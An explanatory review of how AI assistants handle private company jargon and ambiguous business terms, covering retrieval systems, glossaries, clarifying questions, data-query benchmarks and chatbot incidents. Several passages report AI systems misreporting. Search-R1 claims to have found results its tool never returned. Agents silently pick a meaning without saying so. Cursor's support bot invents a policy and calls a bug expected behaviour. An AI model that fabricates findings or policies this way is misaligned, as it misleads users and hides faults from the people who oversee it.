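Answering from memory can be reasonable for Wikipedia questions, but nobody has shown what these models would do with a private term. They might decline because they remember nothing or, if the term is an acronym, give a public meaning. Chandradevan and colleagues say their test may not represent some cases, including private data.

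Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only correct answers, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after a failure message, its reasoning included a claim to have found something that the tool never returned.

These results also assume that the tool can detect when its search has failed. The researchers knew which articles they had deleted, so they could trigger the message every time. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, a lightweight detector that used only search scores caught 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets. A stricter detector, which used a language model to check each passage, caught 61% and 71%, but it also blocked around a third of the answerable questions.

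### What to return for a term with no match

Detecting a failed search is easier when the user asks about a specific term, such as "FZ". Checking whether those letters appear anywhere in the index is easier than judging whether a passage answers a question. The tool should run this exact search alongside any search by meaning. It should also try obvious variants, such as "F.Z.", because otherwise it could report a failure when the index contains a good answer.

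If nothing matches, the tool should leave out the nearest passages and return a short explanation with advice, such as "No file in the sales folder or the wiki contains 'FZ' or 'F.Z.'. The term may still be in use at this company. Ask the user what it means, or say that you could not find a definition." The message should name the places searched because the definition may be in a folder the tool can't open. The second sentence is meant to stop the assistant from telling an employee that the term doesn't exist.

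The developer should also put this advice in the system prompt, since some models follow it better there. Models that tend to answer from memory may still do so with the advice in both places, so the software could also withhold any definition that doesn't come with a passage containing the term.

The tool should respond differently when the files use a term but never define it. If the user asks "When is the PSR due?", the passages may be all the assistant needs, so the tool should return them. If the user asks what PSR means, the tool could report that 50 files use the term and none defines it, and return the passages only if the assistant requests them. Nobody has tested this, but the failed warning suggests that a caution above 50 tempting passages would have little effect.

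## Looking a term up in a glossary, then asking the user

If a company glossary defines "PSR", an assistant can look the term up there. It helps to do this before searching the files, because an assistant that misreads the term may search for the wrong documents. If the glossary has no entry, the assistant can ask the user and save the answer for next time.

### Golden-Retriever, which looks up jargon before searching

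In *Golden-Retriever*, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe a question-answering system for a company's internal technical documents. Several of them worked at Western Digital, which makes data storage devices. In their example, an ordinary RAG system was asked about the "PUC architecture" of a Samsung or Hynix memory chip and read PUC as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". Checking the retrieved documents afterwards can't fully repair such a mistake, because the system has already searched for the wrong thing.

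Golden-Retriever deals with the jargon first:

1. A language model lists the jargon and abbreviations in the question.
2. The model chooses the setting from a prepared list of settings and their descriptions. This matters for terms like "RAG", which means "recombination-activating gene" in genetics.
3. Ordinary software looks up each listed term in a dictionary, which holds its full name, a description and any notes.
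4. The software adds the setting and the definitions to the question.
5. The system searches the documents with the expanded question and answers from what it finds.

"When is the PSR due?" would become something like "In sales, when is the PSR (Pipeline Status Report, a weekly sales document) due?" The search can then find a file that uses only the full name.

The researchers also prepare the documents in advance. Software extracts the text from slides, images and tables, and a model summarizes each portion as an expert in the field might. The summaries go into the database too, which gives the search more text to match.

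An and colleagues took 58 multiple-choice questions covering six subject areas from training documents for new engineers. They gave the questions to three open models and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Questions answered correctly (of 58) | Without documents | Ordinary RAG | Golden-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.2 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Shisa (a version of Llama 3 70B) | 21.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |

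Each question had two to four options, so guessing would score between 14.5 and 29. The models may therefore have known very little without the documents.

Eight of the 11 extra questions that Llama got right with Golden-Retriever came from two subject areas where ordinary RAG had scored slightly lower than using no documents at all. This is what we would expect if misread jargon was sending the search to the wrong files. But the researchers didn't test the dictionary separately from the summaries, so the summaries may account for some of the improvement. Some of the terms, such as PUC, which also describes other companies' chips, may have been industry vocabulary rather than private jargon.

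The system looks up only the terms that the model lists, so An and colleagues also tested how well models spot abbreviations. They inserted made-up ones into questions and counted a success when the model listed all of them. Llama and Mixtral succeeded 90% of the time on average, and Shisa 74%. Random strings of letters are easier to spot because they look odd, though, and a model could well fail to list a familiar word like "Oracle".

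The researchers rejected the simpler method of checking each word of the question against the dictionary, because it misses typos and terms nobody has added yet. But a system could easily use both this check and the model. The check would catch "Oracle" if the dictionary had an entry for it, even if it looked like an ordinary word, and the model would catch unfamiliar terms missing from the dictionary.

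When the dictionary lacks a term, Golden-Retriever replies that it can't answer because the information is missing. It tells the user to check the spelling or contact the manager of the knowledge base, who can add the term. This message is good in some ways, since it doesn't deny that the term exists and it directs the user to somebody who can help. However, the researchers didn't evaluate it, and it probably causes some over-abstention. The system would decline to say when the PSR is due even if a file said "finish the PSR by Friday". It might also decline because the model had listed a public abbreviation, such as "CPU", that nobody had defined. It would be better to search with the original wording before giving up.

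### Why JARGES did not improve search results

Daly and Hederman had a less encouraging result with JARGES, their jargon detector for a university's search engine. To decode each term, a language model trained further on the university's documents suggests substitutes that the search engine can add to a query. For "pav" it suggested "pavilion bar", which is correct, and for "forum" it suggested "cafe" and "restaurant". It did less well with "tangent", the university's workspace for business and innovation, suggesting "climate entrepreneurship" and "social data science", which are related topics but don't explain the term.

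The researchers then added a measure of how jargon-like a term is to the eight signals the search engine already used to rank its results. They scored the order of the top ten results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order. The score was 0.9646 without the new signal and 0.9639 with it, which is no real difference.

This doesn't conflict with the Golden-Retriever result. The university's search engine already had a nearly perfect score, so it had little room to improve. The test also covered only the 20 most frequent queries, and Daly and Hederman think too few of them involved jargon. All of the Golden-Retriever questions contained jargon or abbreviations.

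The two systems also gave the search different information. Golden-Retriever supplied a definition, whereas a high jargon score for "SCSS" shows that the term is unusual but not which document the user wants. JARGES's substitutes are closer to a definition, but they are mainly meant to help the search engine find documents it would otherwise miss, and a test of how well it ranks a fixed set of documents can't measure that.

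### A workplace memory that asks and saves the answer

The plug-in that decodes "ask Todd to do the PSR for Oracle" keeps Claude's notes in plain text files. Anthropic released it as open source in January 2026, according to *Knowledge Work Plugins*, a directory entry for the collection it belongs to. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for an unfamiliar term in up to four places, in this order:

1. A short list of about 30 people, 30 common terms and the user's active projects, which Claude loads for every request.
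2. A full glossary, which can grow indefinitely.
3. Separate files with details about people and projects.
4. The user.

In the request to Todd, Claude finds "Todd" and "PSR" on the short list. "Oracle" isn't there, so Claude searches the glossary and finds that it refers to the $2.3 million deal. Claude now knows what all three terms mean, so it doesn't need to ask the user.

Suppose Kev, the salesperson who received the "Create FZ for PO" email, had been using this plug-in and asked Claude to handle it. Claude would not find "FZ" in any of the files, so it would ask, in Anthropic's wording, "What does X mean? I'll remember it." Kev would reply that an FZ is a new opportunity record in the sales platform. Claude would add this to the glossary, and also to the short list if Kev used the term often, so it would have the definition the next time Kumar asked for an FZ.

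Saving the user's answer spreads the penalty for asking over every use of the term. If an interruption takes 0.2 points off the score, as in the earlier example, and the term comes up ten times, the penalty averages 0.02 points per use.

However, the plan works only if Claude recognizes that a word needs decoding. Claude is told to always decode shorthand before acting, but "Oracle" doesn't look like shorthand. Frequently used names are safer because they are on the short list Claude reads every time. A company could reduce the risk by adding misleading names to that list, even if people rarely use them.

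Neither the instruction file nor Anthropic's page for the plug-in reports an evaluation. The file includes a 90% figure, once as a goal for how much of the daily decoding the short list should cover and once as though the list already covered that much. A useful evaluation would count how often Claude looked up words like "Oracle", how often the saved meaning was right, and how many questions users had to answer in their first week.

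### How stored definitions go wrong

A glossary entry can be out of date. Under Anthropic's instructions, a term comes off the short list when people stop using it but stays in the glossary. This helps someone who needs the old meaning to read last year's emails, but it causes trouble if the company reuses a name. If "Phoenix" was a database migration in spring and is an office move by autumn, the old entry will still look like a match. The plug-in has a command that sorts through stale items and checks the memory for gaps, but a term whose meaning has changed still has an entry, so it doesn't show up as a gap.

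A term can also have two current meanings. Anthropic's sample files contain an example, apparently by accident. The glossary defines "oracle" as the sales deal, but the file on Project Phoenix describes a migration "from legacy Oracle to PostgreSQL", where Oracle is database software. Todd handles the status reports for deals and also owns the migration's budget, so "ask Todd what Oracle will cost us" could refer to the deal or the database. The instructions contain no rule for choosing.

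Golden-Retriever identifies the setting of a question and looks up the term's meaning there. This works when the question contains a clue to the setting, but An and colleagues observe that users rarely provide one. If the assistant can't tell which meaning applies, it should offer the possibilities in a question such as "Do you mean the Oracle Systems deal or the Oracle database?" This is easier to answer than "What does Oracle mean?", which might seem silly to a user.

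A user can also give a wrong answer. A new employee may reply that PSR means "project status report" because it sounds right, and Claude will then save the guess as a fact. The saved error could do more harm than a single bad guess, since Claude will apply it every time and has no reason to ask again. The sample glossary has columns for the term, its meaning and its context, but none for who supplied the meaning or when. With those columns, Claude could give more weight to a definition from the finance lead than to one from a new employee or one it had inferred from old emails.

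An assistant that asks about everything is tiresome. An email with five unknown terms could lead to five questions, which at 0.2 points each would cancel out the value of a correct answer. Anthropic reduces the problem by first scanning the user's chat, calendar, email and documents, so Claude starts with a partial glossary. The assistant can also ask its questions in one message and only ask about terms that affect the task.

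### When to ask and when to guess openly

Asking makes sense because the user normally knows the answer and can give it in a few seconds. The reason to ask is strongest when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo, such as emailing a customer. It is also strong when a term is opaque. With "FZ", the assistant has nothing to base a guess on, so a flagged guess would mostly waste the user's time.

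The case for flagging a guess instead of asking is that asking stops the work. The user may be in a meeting for the next two hours and would probably rather come back to a draft with one wrong phrase than to a question. A note such as "I have assumed that PSR means project status report" also lets the user correct the guess, and they can ignore it if the guess is right.

But this depends on the reader already knowing what the term means. A new employee has no reason to reject "project status report", and may well be more inclined to believe it after reading it in a neat draft. The user may also copy the draft into an email without the note that flags the term.

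Sometimes the assistant can repeat a term without asking or guessing what it means. To pass on the request, Claude could write "Could you do the PSR for Oracle?" and Todd would understand it. Claude has to know which Todd to write to, but it would need to know what a PSR is only if it had to prepare one itself. When Claude is just passing on the request, the instruction to always decode shorthand seems too strict, because a wrong expansion would introduce an error that copying the letters avoids.

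A reasonable policy is to ask the user what a term means when the answer would change what the assistant does and nobody knowledgeable will check the result before it takes effect. Otherwise, the assistant can repeat the term, or guess its meaning and say that it is a guess.

### PassiveQA, which trains a model to choose

A developer could also train a model to make this decision. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. The model should answer if no necessary information is missing, ask if the user could plausibly supply what is missing, and abstain if no reply from the user would help. For example, if a user asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay, the answer may depend on how long they have worked for their employer. The user knows this, so the assistant should ask.

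Without training, the model chose correctly 34% of the time on 900 examples divided equally among the three actions, about the same as picking at random. Better retrieval did not change this and raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. A set of fixed rules, such as asking the user when the retrieved passages conflict, raised correct choices to 38% and lowered the hallucination rate to 33.8%.

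Baidya then trained the model on 9,000 examples from four public datasets. The results are F1 scores, which are high only if the model finds most of the cases that call for an action and seldom chooses that action wrongly. The trained model averaged 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the fixed rules. It scored 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking.

The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Baidya tested the trained model on a different set of examples, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Each example also included a list of missing information, which Baidya left empty whenever the right action was to answer, and this gave away part of the solution. A real assistant would have to work out for itself whether anything was missing. In the abstract, Baidya also credits the trained model with lowering the hallucination rate to 33.8%, but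 the fixed rules produced that figure.

A clarifying question can be useless, as in one of PassiveQA's training examples, where the user asks how an album sold and the "correct" response is "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?" This asks the user for the information they wanted. Baidya reports that every clarifying question in the evaluation was properly formed, but this one would count as properly formed too. If a user asks when the PSR is due and the assistant doesn't know, it shouldn't ask them for the deadline, though it could usefully ask which PSR they mean.

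The model also did much worse in longer conversations, choosing correctly 78.4% of the time on single questions but 25.6% when there were earlier turns. Baidya attributes this mainly to a limit on input length, which often cut off the earlier turns. The limit should be fairly easy to raise, but the weakness matters here because asking a question always makes the conversation longer, and asking Kev what FZ means is of little use if the model then loses his reply.

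### Asking other employees

If the user doesn't know a term, a colleague might. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI agent that questions employees to recover knowledge that nobody has written down. The agent had to describe a table of company data, including what each column meant. Column names are often private terms, so the agent's task was similar to asking colleagues what jargon means.

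The researchers simulated companies of 20, 75 or 200 employees, with GPT-4o mini playing every employee. One employee started out knowing everything about the table, and parts of that knowledge spread to colleagues the way a disease does. The agent knew the official hierarchy but not who talked to whom. It started with someone junior, to avoid bothering managers, and gave priority to anyone an employee recommended. After each reply, it updated its description, scored the result, identified what was still missing and decided whether to continue with the same person.

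In 820 of 864 simulations (94.9%), the agent achieved what the researchers call full-knowledge recall, which means only that its final description mentioned every column. The agent had the column names from the start, so it could have passed by repeating them.

Other measures reflect the quality of the descriptions better but are harder to interpret. An automatic judge rated the column descriptions 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the originals and 2.65 out of 5 for coherence. The agent gave its own descriptions an average of 7.43 out of 10, but only 6.75 when it could see the correct version, so it was somewhat overconfident about what it had learned.

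In the companies with 200 employees, the agent reached the one person who knew everything only 14% of the time. Across all the simulations, whether it reached that person made almost no difference to how faithful the descriptions were. So an assistant may be able to piece together a term's meaning from several people who each know part of it.

However, the agent interrupted people often. It contacted them about 9 times per table in the smallest companies and 36 times in the largest, counting repeat contacts. Real employees would be less patient than simulated ones, and would probably start ignoring the agent well before the 36th message. That many interruptions might be acceptable for documenting an important database, but not for finding out what one abbreviation means. The researchers work with Kunumi, a Brazilian company that is trying the method on its own staff, and report better documentation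 so far but give no figures.

For a single term, the person who wrote the message containing it is usually a better place to start, because they almost certainly know what it means. If Kev didn't know what an FZ was, Claude could suggest that he ask Kumar. In most cases Claude should let the user send the question, because asking the wrong colleague could reveal a confidential code name.

### What the developers' published guidance recommends

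The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included the headings "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Both were guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the document. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives a reason to ask: some actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants.

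The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that faces an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. For example, if "PSR" has two meanings at a company and a user asks when the PSR is due, the model could give the due date of each.

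OpenAI wants its models to behave this way, but they don't always. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. The constitution presumably leaves Claude more room to judge when to ask. For private terms, though, Anthropic's plug-in has a definite rule that Claude should ask the user about any term the files don't explain.

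Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, a model using memories and other context should adapt to what it knows about the user without overriding the details of the request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. Silently applying a preference such as 25-minute meetings is fine, but silently interpreting a private term is risky. If Claude wrongly takes "Oracle" to mean the sales deal and doesn't say so, the user may not notice until the message has gone to the wrong people. Writing "the Oracle Systems deal" at first mention adds three words and lets the user catch the mistake.

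## Ordinary words with a company's own definition

A model may recognize that "FZ" is unfamiliar. "Active customer" is harder to catch because it looks familiar, so a model can write a database query using the ordinary meaning without looking up the company's definition or asking for it.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested this with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which gave some common words new meanings and kept the usual meanings of others. One of its three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had much more trouble when a local meaning was missing (44%, compared with 15% for words used in their usual sense). The study also tested contracts, where a clause can use a defined term without any sign that its meaning is unusually narrow.

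### Four answers to one question

Suppose a company has six customers. On May 12, 2026, the chief executive asks an assistant, "How many active customers did we have last quarter?" The database contains these records, and all the subscriptions began in 2025:

| Customer | Purchase in 2026 | Paid subscription ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | January 14 | December 31, 2026 |
| Birch | February 9 | April 10, 2026 |
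| Corvid | April 20 | April 15, 2026 |
| Dunmore | None | September 30, 2026 |
| Elgin | April 22 | No subscription |
| Farrow | April 3 | July 31, 2026 |

The sales team calls a customer active if they bought something during the quarter, but the finance team requires a paid subscription on the quarter's last day. The company's fiscal year starts on February 1, so its last quarter ran from February to April, while the last calendar quarter ran from January to March.

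| Definition of "active" | January to March | February to April |
|---|---|---|
| Bought something during the quarter | 2 | 4 |
| Had a paid subscription on the last day | 5 | 3 |

All four queries would run without errors, and each total looks plausible on its own. Switching from the calendar quarter to the fiscal quarter doubles the sales team's total but lowers the finance team's.

Small doubts also add up. Under the earlier scoring rule with L = 1, answering is better than asking a knowledgeable user only if the assistant is more than 87.5% likely to be right. An assistant that is 90% sure of the definition and 90% sure of the calendar meets that threshold on each. But if the two are independent, it is only 81% sure of both, so it should ask.

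### What the Data Agent Benchmark measures

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) studied six enterprises that were building AI agents to answer questions about company data. One, which makes project-management software, gave the example "Which deals are 'at risk'?" The company counts a deal as at risk if it is less than 50% likely to succeed and due to close within 30 days, or if the account has billing problems or declining usage. An agent could read every record in the database without finding these thresholds.

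The researchers identified four difficulties: data spread across several databases, identifiers written in different formats, facts buried in free text, and the need for knowledge that can't be inferred from the data. They built all four into the Data Agent Benchmark, released in March 2026. A later version has 104 questions about 17 datasets, and 62% of the questions need domain knowledge.

Three agents attempted each question five times. GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Even when one correct attempt out of five was enough to count a question as solved, the best score rose only to 70%.

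However, these scores are weak evidence about private meanings. The enterprises' data was confidential, so Ma and colleagues used public datasets, and much of the knowledge needed to answer their questions is public too. For example, an agent has to know that stock volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. The researchers also reworded ambiguous questions until the intended answer was clear. One question about customer service staff includes a definition of what counts as a transfer.

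The error analysis has no category for missing definitions. Among completed attempts that gave a wrong answer, 57% carried out the plan incorrectly, 31% had a plan that couldn't have worked, and 11% used the wrong data. An attempt in which the agent applied its own test for "at risk" would probably fall into the second group. The researchers drew up these categories from 30 failures on a dataset of book reviews. None of the questions in that dataset needs domain knowledge, so the researchers were unlikely to find a missing definition.

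Removing a file of hints changed the agents' scores by between −4 and +2 percentage points. But the file mixed definitions with warnings about corrupted data, so this doesn't measure how much the definitions alone help.

### How much a supplied definition helps

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using real questions from staff at one enterprise. The questions depend on internal metrics, fiscal-year rules and similar conventions, and the system must answer by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. On a sample of 212 questions, *EntSQL* compares human experts with Claude Code, the best of the eight systems tested.

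| Information supplied | Claude Code correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and database structure | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The same, plus a long company document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and structure, plus the relevant rules in brief | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The experts mainly lacked the rules. Claude Code also did better with the rules, but it still failed on most questions, partly because the queries were long and complicated.

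Liao and colleagues also classified 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. The main error was a wrong filter (a condition that decides which records count) in 54.6% of them and a wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period, in 14.4%. In the question about active customers, "active" is a filter and "last quarter" is a scope.

Definitions seem to help more when the queries are simpler. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three leading models 100 questions about a retail database. The models got between 45.5% and 50.5% right when given only the database structure, and between 67.7% and 68.7% when also given a document of about 4 kilobytes that explained the metrics and how to interpret ambiguous phrases. The choice of model hardly mattered. Rumiantsau and Fokeev's company, Cube, sells software for managing such definitions,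 but they have published the code and data, so others can check the result.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) collects questions from three private data warehouses. To find rooms in the "Stata building", for example, a model has to discover that the database lists it as building 32. In a later revision of the study, GPT-5.2 got 10.8% of the questions right without help and 30.1% with hints. The hints also covered which tables to use and how to break the question down, so company knowledge accounts for only part of the gain.

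### How often models ask

A model that can't find a definition could ask for it. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has database questions that require this, created partly by deleting entries from a knowledge base. In one, the meaning of "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, and the entry for AVS is missing. A simulated user can explain the score if the model asks.

GPT-5 did poorly when it had to ask its own questions, but much better when it received the clarifications other models had obtained. Its main weakness was therefore asking questions rather than writing queries.

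*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 171 of these questions, all of which it could answer once it had every clarification. The questions had 3.6 ambiguities on average. Opus was right 22.8% of the time when it couldn't interact with the user or the database, and 74.3% when it could interact with both. But it asked only 2.3 questions on average, and many of its right answers rested on an assumption it never checked.

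| Outcome when Opus could ask | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right, after asking about every ambiguity | 33.9% |
| Right, with at least one ambiguity unasked | 40.4% |
| Wrong, with at least one ambiguity unasked | 17.0% |
| Wrong, despite asking about every ambiguity | 8.7% |

On 57.4% of the questions, Opus left at least one ambiguity unasked about, and it answered about 70% of those questions correctly. That is well below the 87.5% accuracy needed for answering to beat asking in the earlier example. Most offices would see lower rates of both asking and assuming, because these researchers chose questions with several ambiguities each.

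Giving Opus all the database information at the start made it ask slightly fewer questions and lowered its accuracy to 69.6%. Telling it to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but nearly five of the ten were about minor points or things the user couldn't answer.

Li and colleagues found a better compromise. Opus wrote a list of questions, and the software rejected Opus's final query until Opus had asked or deliberately dropped each question. Wrong answers with something left unasked fell from 17.0% to 8.2%, and Opus asked 4.2 questions on average. When the researchers only told Opus to make and follow such a list, it planned 4.1 questions and asked 3.3.

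Models can do even worse when nobody invites them to ask. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on data-science tasks with two plausible columns to predict and no indication of which one the user wanted. The agents chose the wrong column 39 to 63% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, and never mentioned that there had been a choice. Letting them ask one question recovered much of the lost performance. But the agents asked needless questions on clear tasks when prompts encouraged asking, and guessed silently on ambiguous ones when prompts were more cautious about it.

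Ordinary words cause the same problem in programming. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that when a model gets a single turn, its most common failure with ambiguous terms is to assume the most likely meaning without saying so. For instance, a model may assume that to "clean up" the data means to delete incomplete rows.

### A list of definitions that the assistant must use

A company can avoid many of these questions by keeping a list of approved definitions. Software can search every question for "active customer", just as it can for a glossary term like "Oracle", so the model doesn't have to detect it.

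*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested such a list on 100 questions about a fictional company's car-dealership data. The company counts only certain repairs toward "service revenue", such as closed orders from retail customers. With only the database structure, Claude Opus 4.8 left out required filters on 78% of the questions and got none of the figures right. With the approved definitions in its prompt, it left out none of these filters, and its accuracy rose to 50%.

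A third version also checked each query against the rules before running it, and its accuracy reached 95.1%. But only this version received the rules on which dealers' data each user could see, so the jump from 50% to 95.1% is weak evidence that enforcing a definition works better than simply supplying it.

Models don't always follow the definitions they are given. In a translation experiment, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models used a supplied meaning for a familiar word about 75% of the time when the prompt said the word "means" something, and 57% when it said "may mean". A list of definitions should therefore state them without hedging. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) found that unusual uses of a word elsewhere in the prompt could override an explicit definition. Old reports in the prompt that use "active" differently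 might have the same effect. Storing the formula for such a term in ordinary software is safer, because the model then only has to choose the right entry and the dates.

A list doesn't define terms that aren't on it. Pillai included undefined metrics in a harder test, and Opus made up a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. Pillai counts this as a failure, although the phrase has a standard public meaning and many users would find a refusal annoying. Making up a formula for a "complaint severity index", another of the undefined metrics, would be much worse.

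Someone also has to settle disagreements. If the sales and finance teams both have good reasons for their definitions of "active", the list needs two entries, each with an owner and a calendar. OpenAI's in-house data agent takes its metric definitions from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, according to ZenML's *Building an AI Data Agent for Enterprise-Scale Analytics*. This saves people from writing the definitions down again, but definitions in scattered documents are more likely to conflict.

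### An answer that states its definition

Whether or not there is a list, the assistant can include the definition in its answer: "Four customers were active last quarter, counting those who bought something between February 1 and April 30." The chief executive can then see that the answer uses the sales team's definition and the fiscal quarter. "Four, using the standard definition of active" wouldn't help, because the chief executive couldn't tell which definition that is.

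A model can flag a guess only if it detects that it is guessing, but software can always state the definition, because every database query contains the conditions and dates it used. The software can print these in plain language beside each figure. Pillai's system returns the definitions and filters with its answers. Three of Pillai's questions didn't specify a year, and the system used the current year to date while the answer key assumed 2025. A user who saw the dates could have corrected this easily.

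The definition should stay with the number when people copy it, so a chart label should read "Customers with a purchase, February to April 2026" rather than "Active customers". None of these studies tested how often readers notice a wrong definition, and a busy reader may look only at the number.

Sometimes the assistant can calculate the figure under each likely definition. If the totals agree, it doesn't need to ask. If they differ, it can reply, "There were four by purchases and three by paid subscriptions from February to April." This is often better than asking first, since the user gets a usable answer immediately and may not have known there were two definitions.

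Stating the assumed definition is enough when the reader knows what the company means by the term, will see the definition before relying on the figure, and can get a new figure quickly. A sales manager exploring the data would normally meet all three conditions.

As with other private terms, the assistant should stop and ask for the definition when nobody is likely to catch a serious mistake in time. Examples include calculating figures for investors or bonuses, and starting long jobs such as training a forecasting model, where a wrong definition could waste a day. If the user doesn't know the definition, the assistant should direct them to whoever owns the metric.

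The assistant should also ask before it acts on the definition. Suppose the chief executive says, "Close the accounts of customers who weren't active last quarter." If the assistant counts as active only customers who made a purchase from January to March, it will close four accounts, including those of Dunmore and Farrow, who both have paid subscriptions. A note explaining the definition would reach the chief executive after the accounts had closed.

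## Customer service bots that invented company rules

Companies also use assistants to answer customers' questions, which often contain ordinary phrases that the company has its own rules for, such as "bereavement fare" or "travel credit". The chief executive who asked about active customers might recognize a wrong definition, but a customer normally can't and may spend money because of the bot's answer.

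### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-documented case. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. When Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them, it replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

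The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount on November 17, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

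Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no way to know which part of the website was accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

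The decision has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a clear term would have protected the airline. Lawyers still refer to the case. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) cites it in considering whether a South African company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements.

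However, the case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation was about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance and got the rule wrong. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy fabricated, but nobody has established that software made it up. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but it isn't known whether the chatbot could read that page.

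### Cursor's login policy

The second case did involve an AI system. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported.

Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread among software developers, some of whom reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, the company refunded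 the user and began labeling AI replies.

Cursor has not published which documents the bot could read, so we don't know whether it searched any before answering. Better retrieval might have helped a little. For example, a help page about using Cursor on several machines would have contradicted the reply. But no document could have explained the logouts if the staff hadn't yet found the bug.

The user's question also made it easy to answer with an invented policy. A user who asks "Why does Cursor log me out?" assumes there is a reason, and a security rule is a plausible one. The bot told users that the logouts were "expected behavior", which gave them a reason to stop reporting a fault the engineers needed to hear about. Opus did something similar when it told Kev there were no leads.

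Labeling the bot's replies is an improvement, since the name "Sam" suggested that an employee had checked the policy. But a customer who knows that a bot wrote the email still can't tell whether the policy exists.

### United Airlines's travel credit

A 2026 case involves a rule that may have been real but didn't apply to the customer. NBC 5 Chicago reported it on September 16, and Ball (2026) summarizes the report in *This Week in AI Docs*. Alison Gil asked United's chatbot how long her $200 credit in TravelBank, the airline's account for travel funds, would last. According to a screenshot she kept, the chatbot replied that the credit would stay active for five years from the date of deposit.

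Within weeks, however, United emailed her that the funds would expire on September 27, 2026. She says the company told her that the real limit was one year and that it couldn't change this. United later told the station that the bot had given her "the wrong information for her situation", because the expiry date depends on how a customer received the funds. It also pointed to a disclaimer that the bot's information may not always be complete. After the station got involved, United sent her a $200 travel certificate. Ball doesn't mention any change to the bot.

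Ball points out that five years may be correct for some other kind of credit. If so, the answer could have passed a check that tested only whether a company document supported it. The sales employee who receives the factory's definition of PSR has the same problem, because the document is accurate but applies to somebody else.

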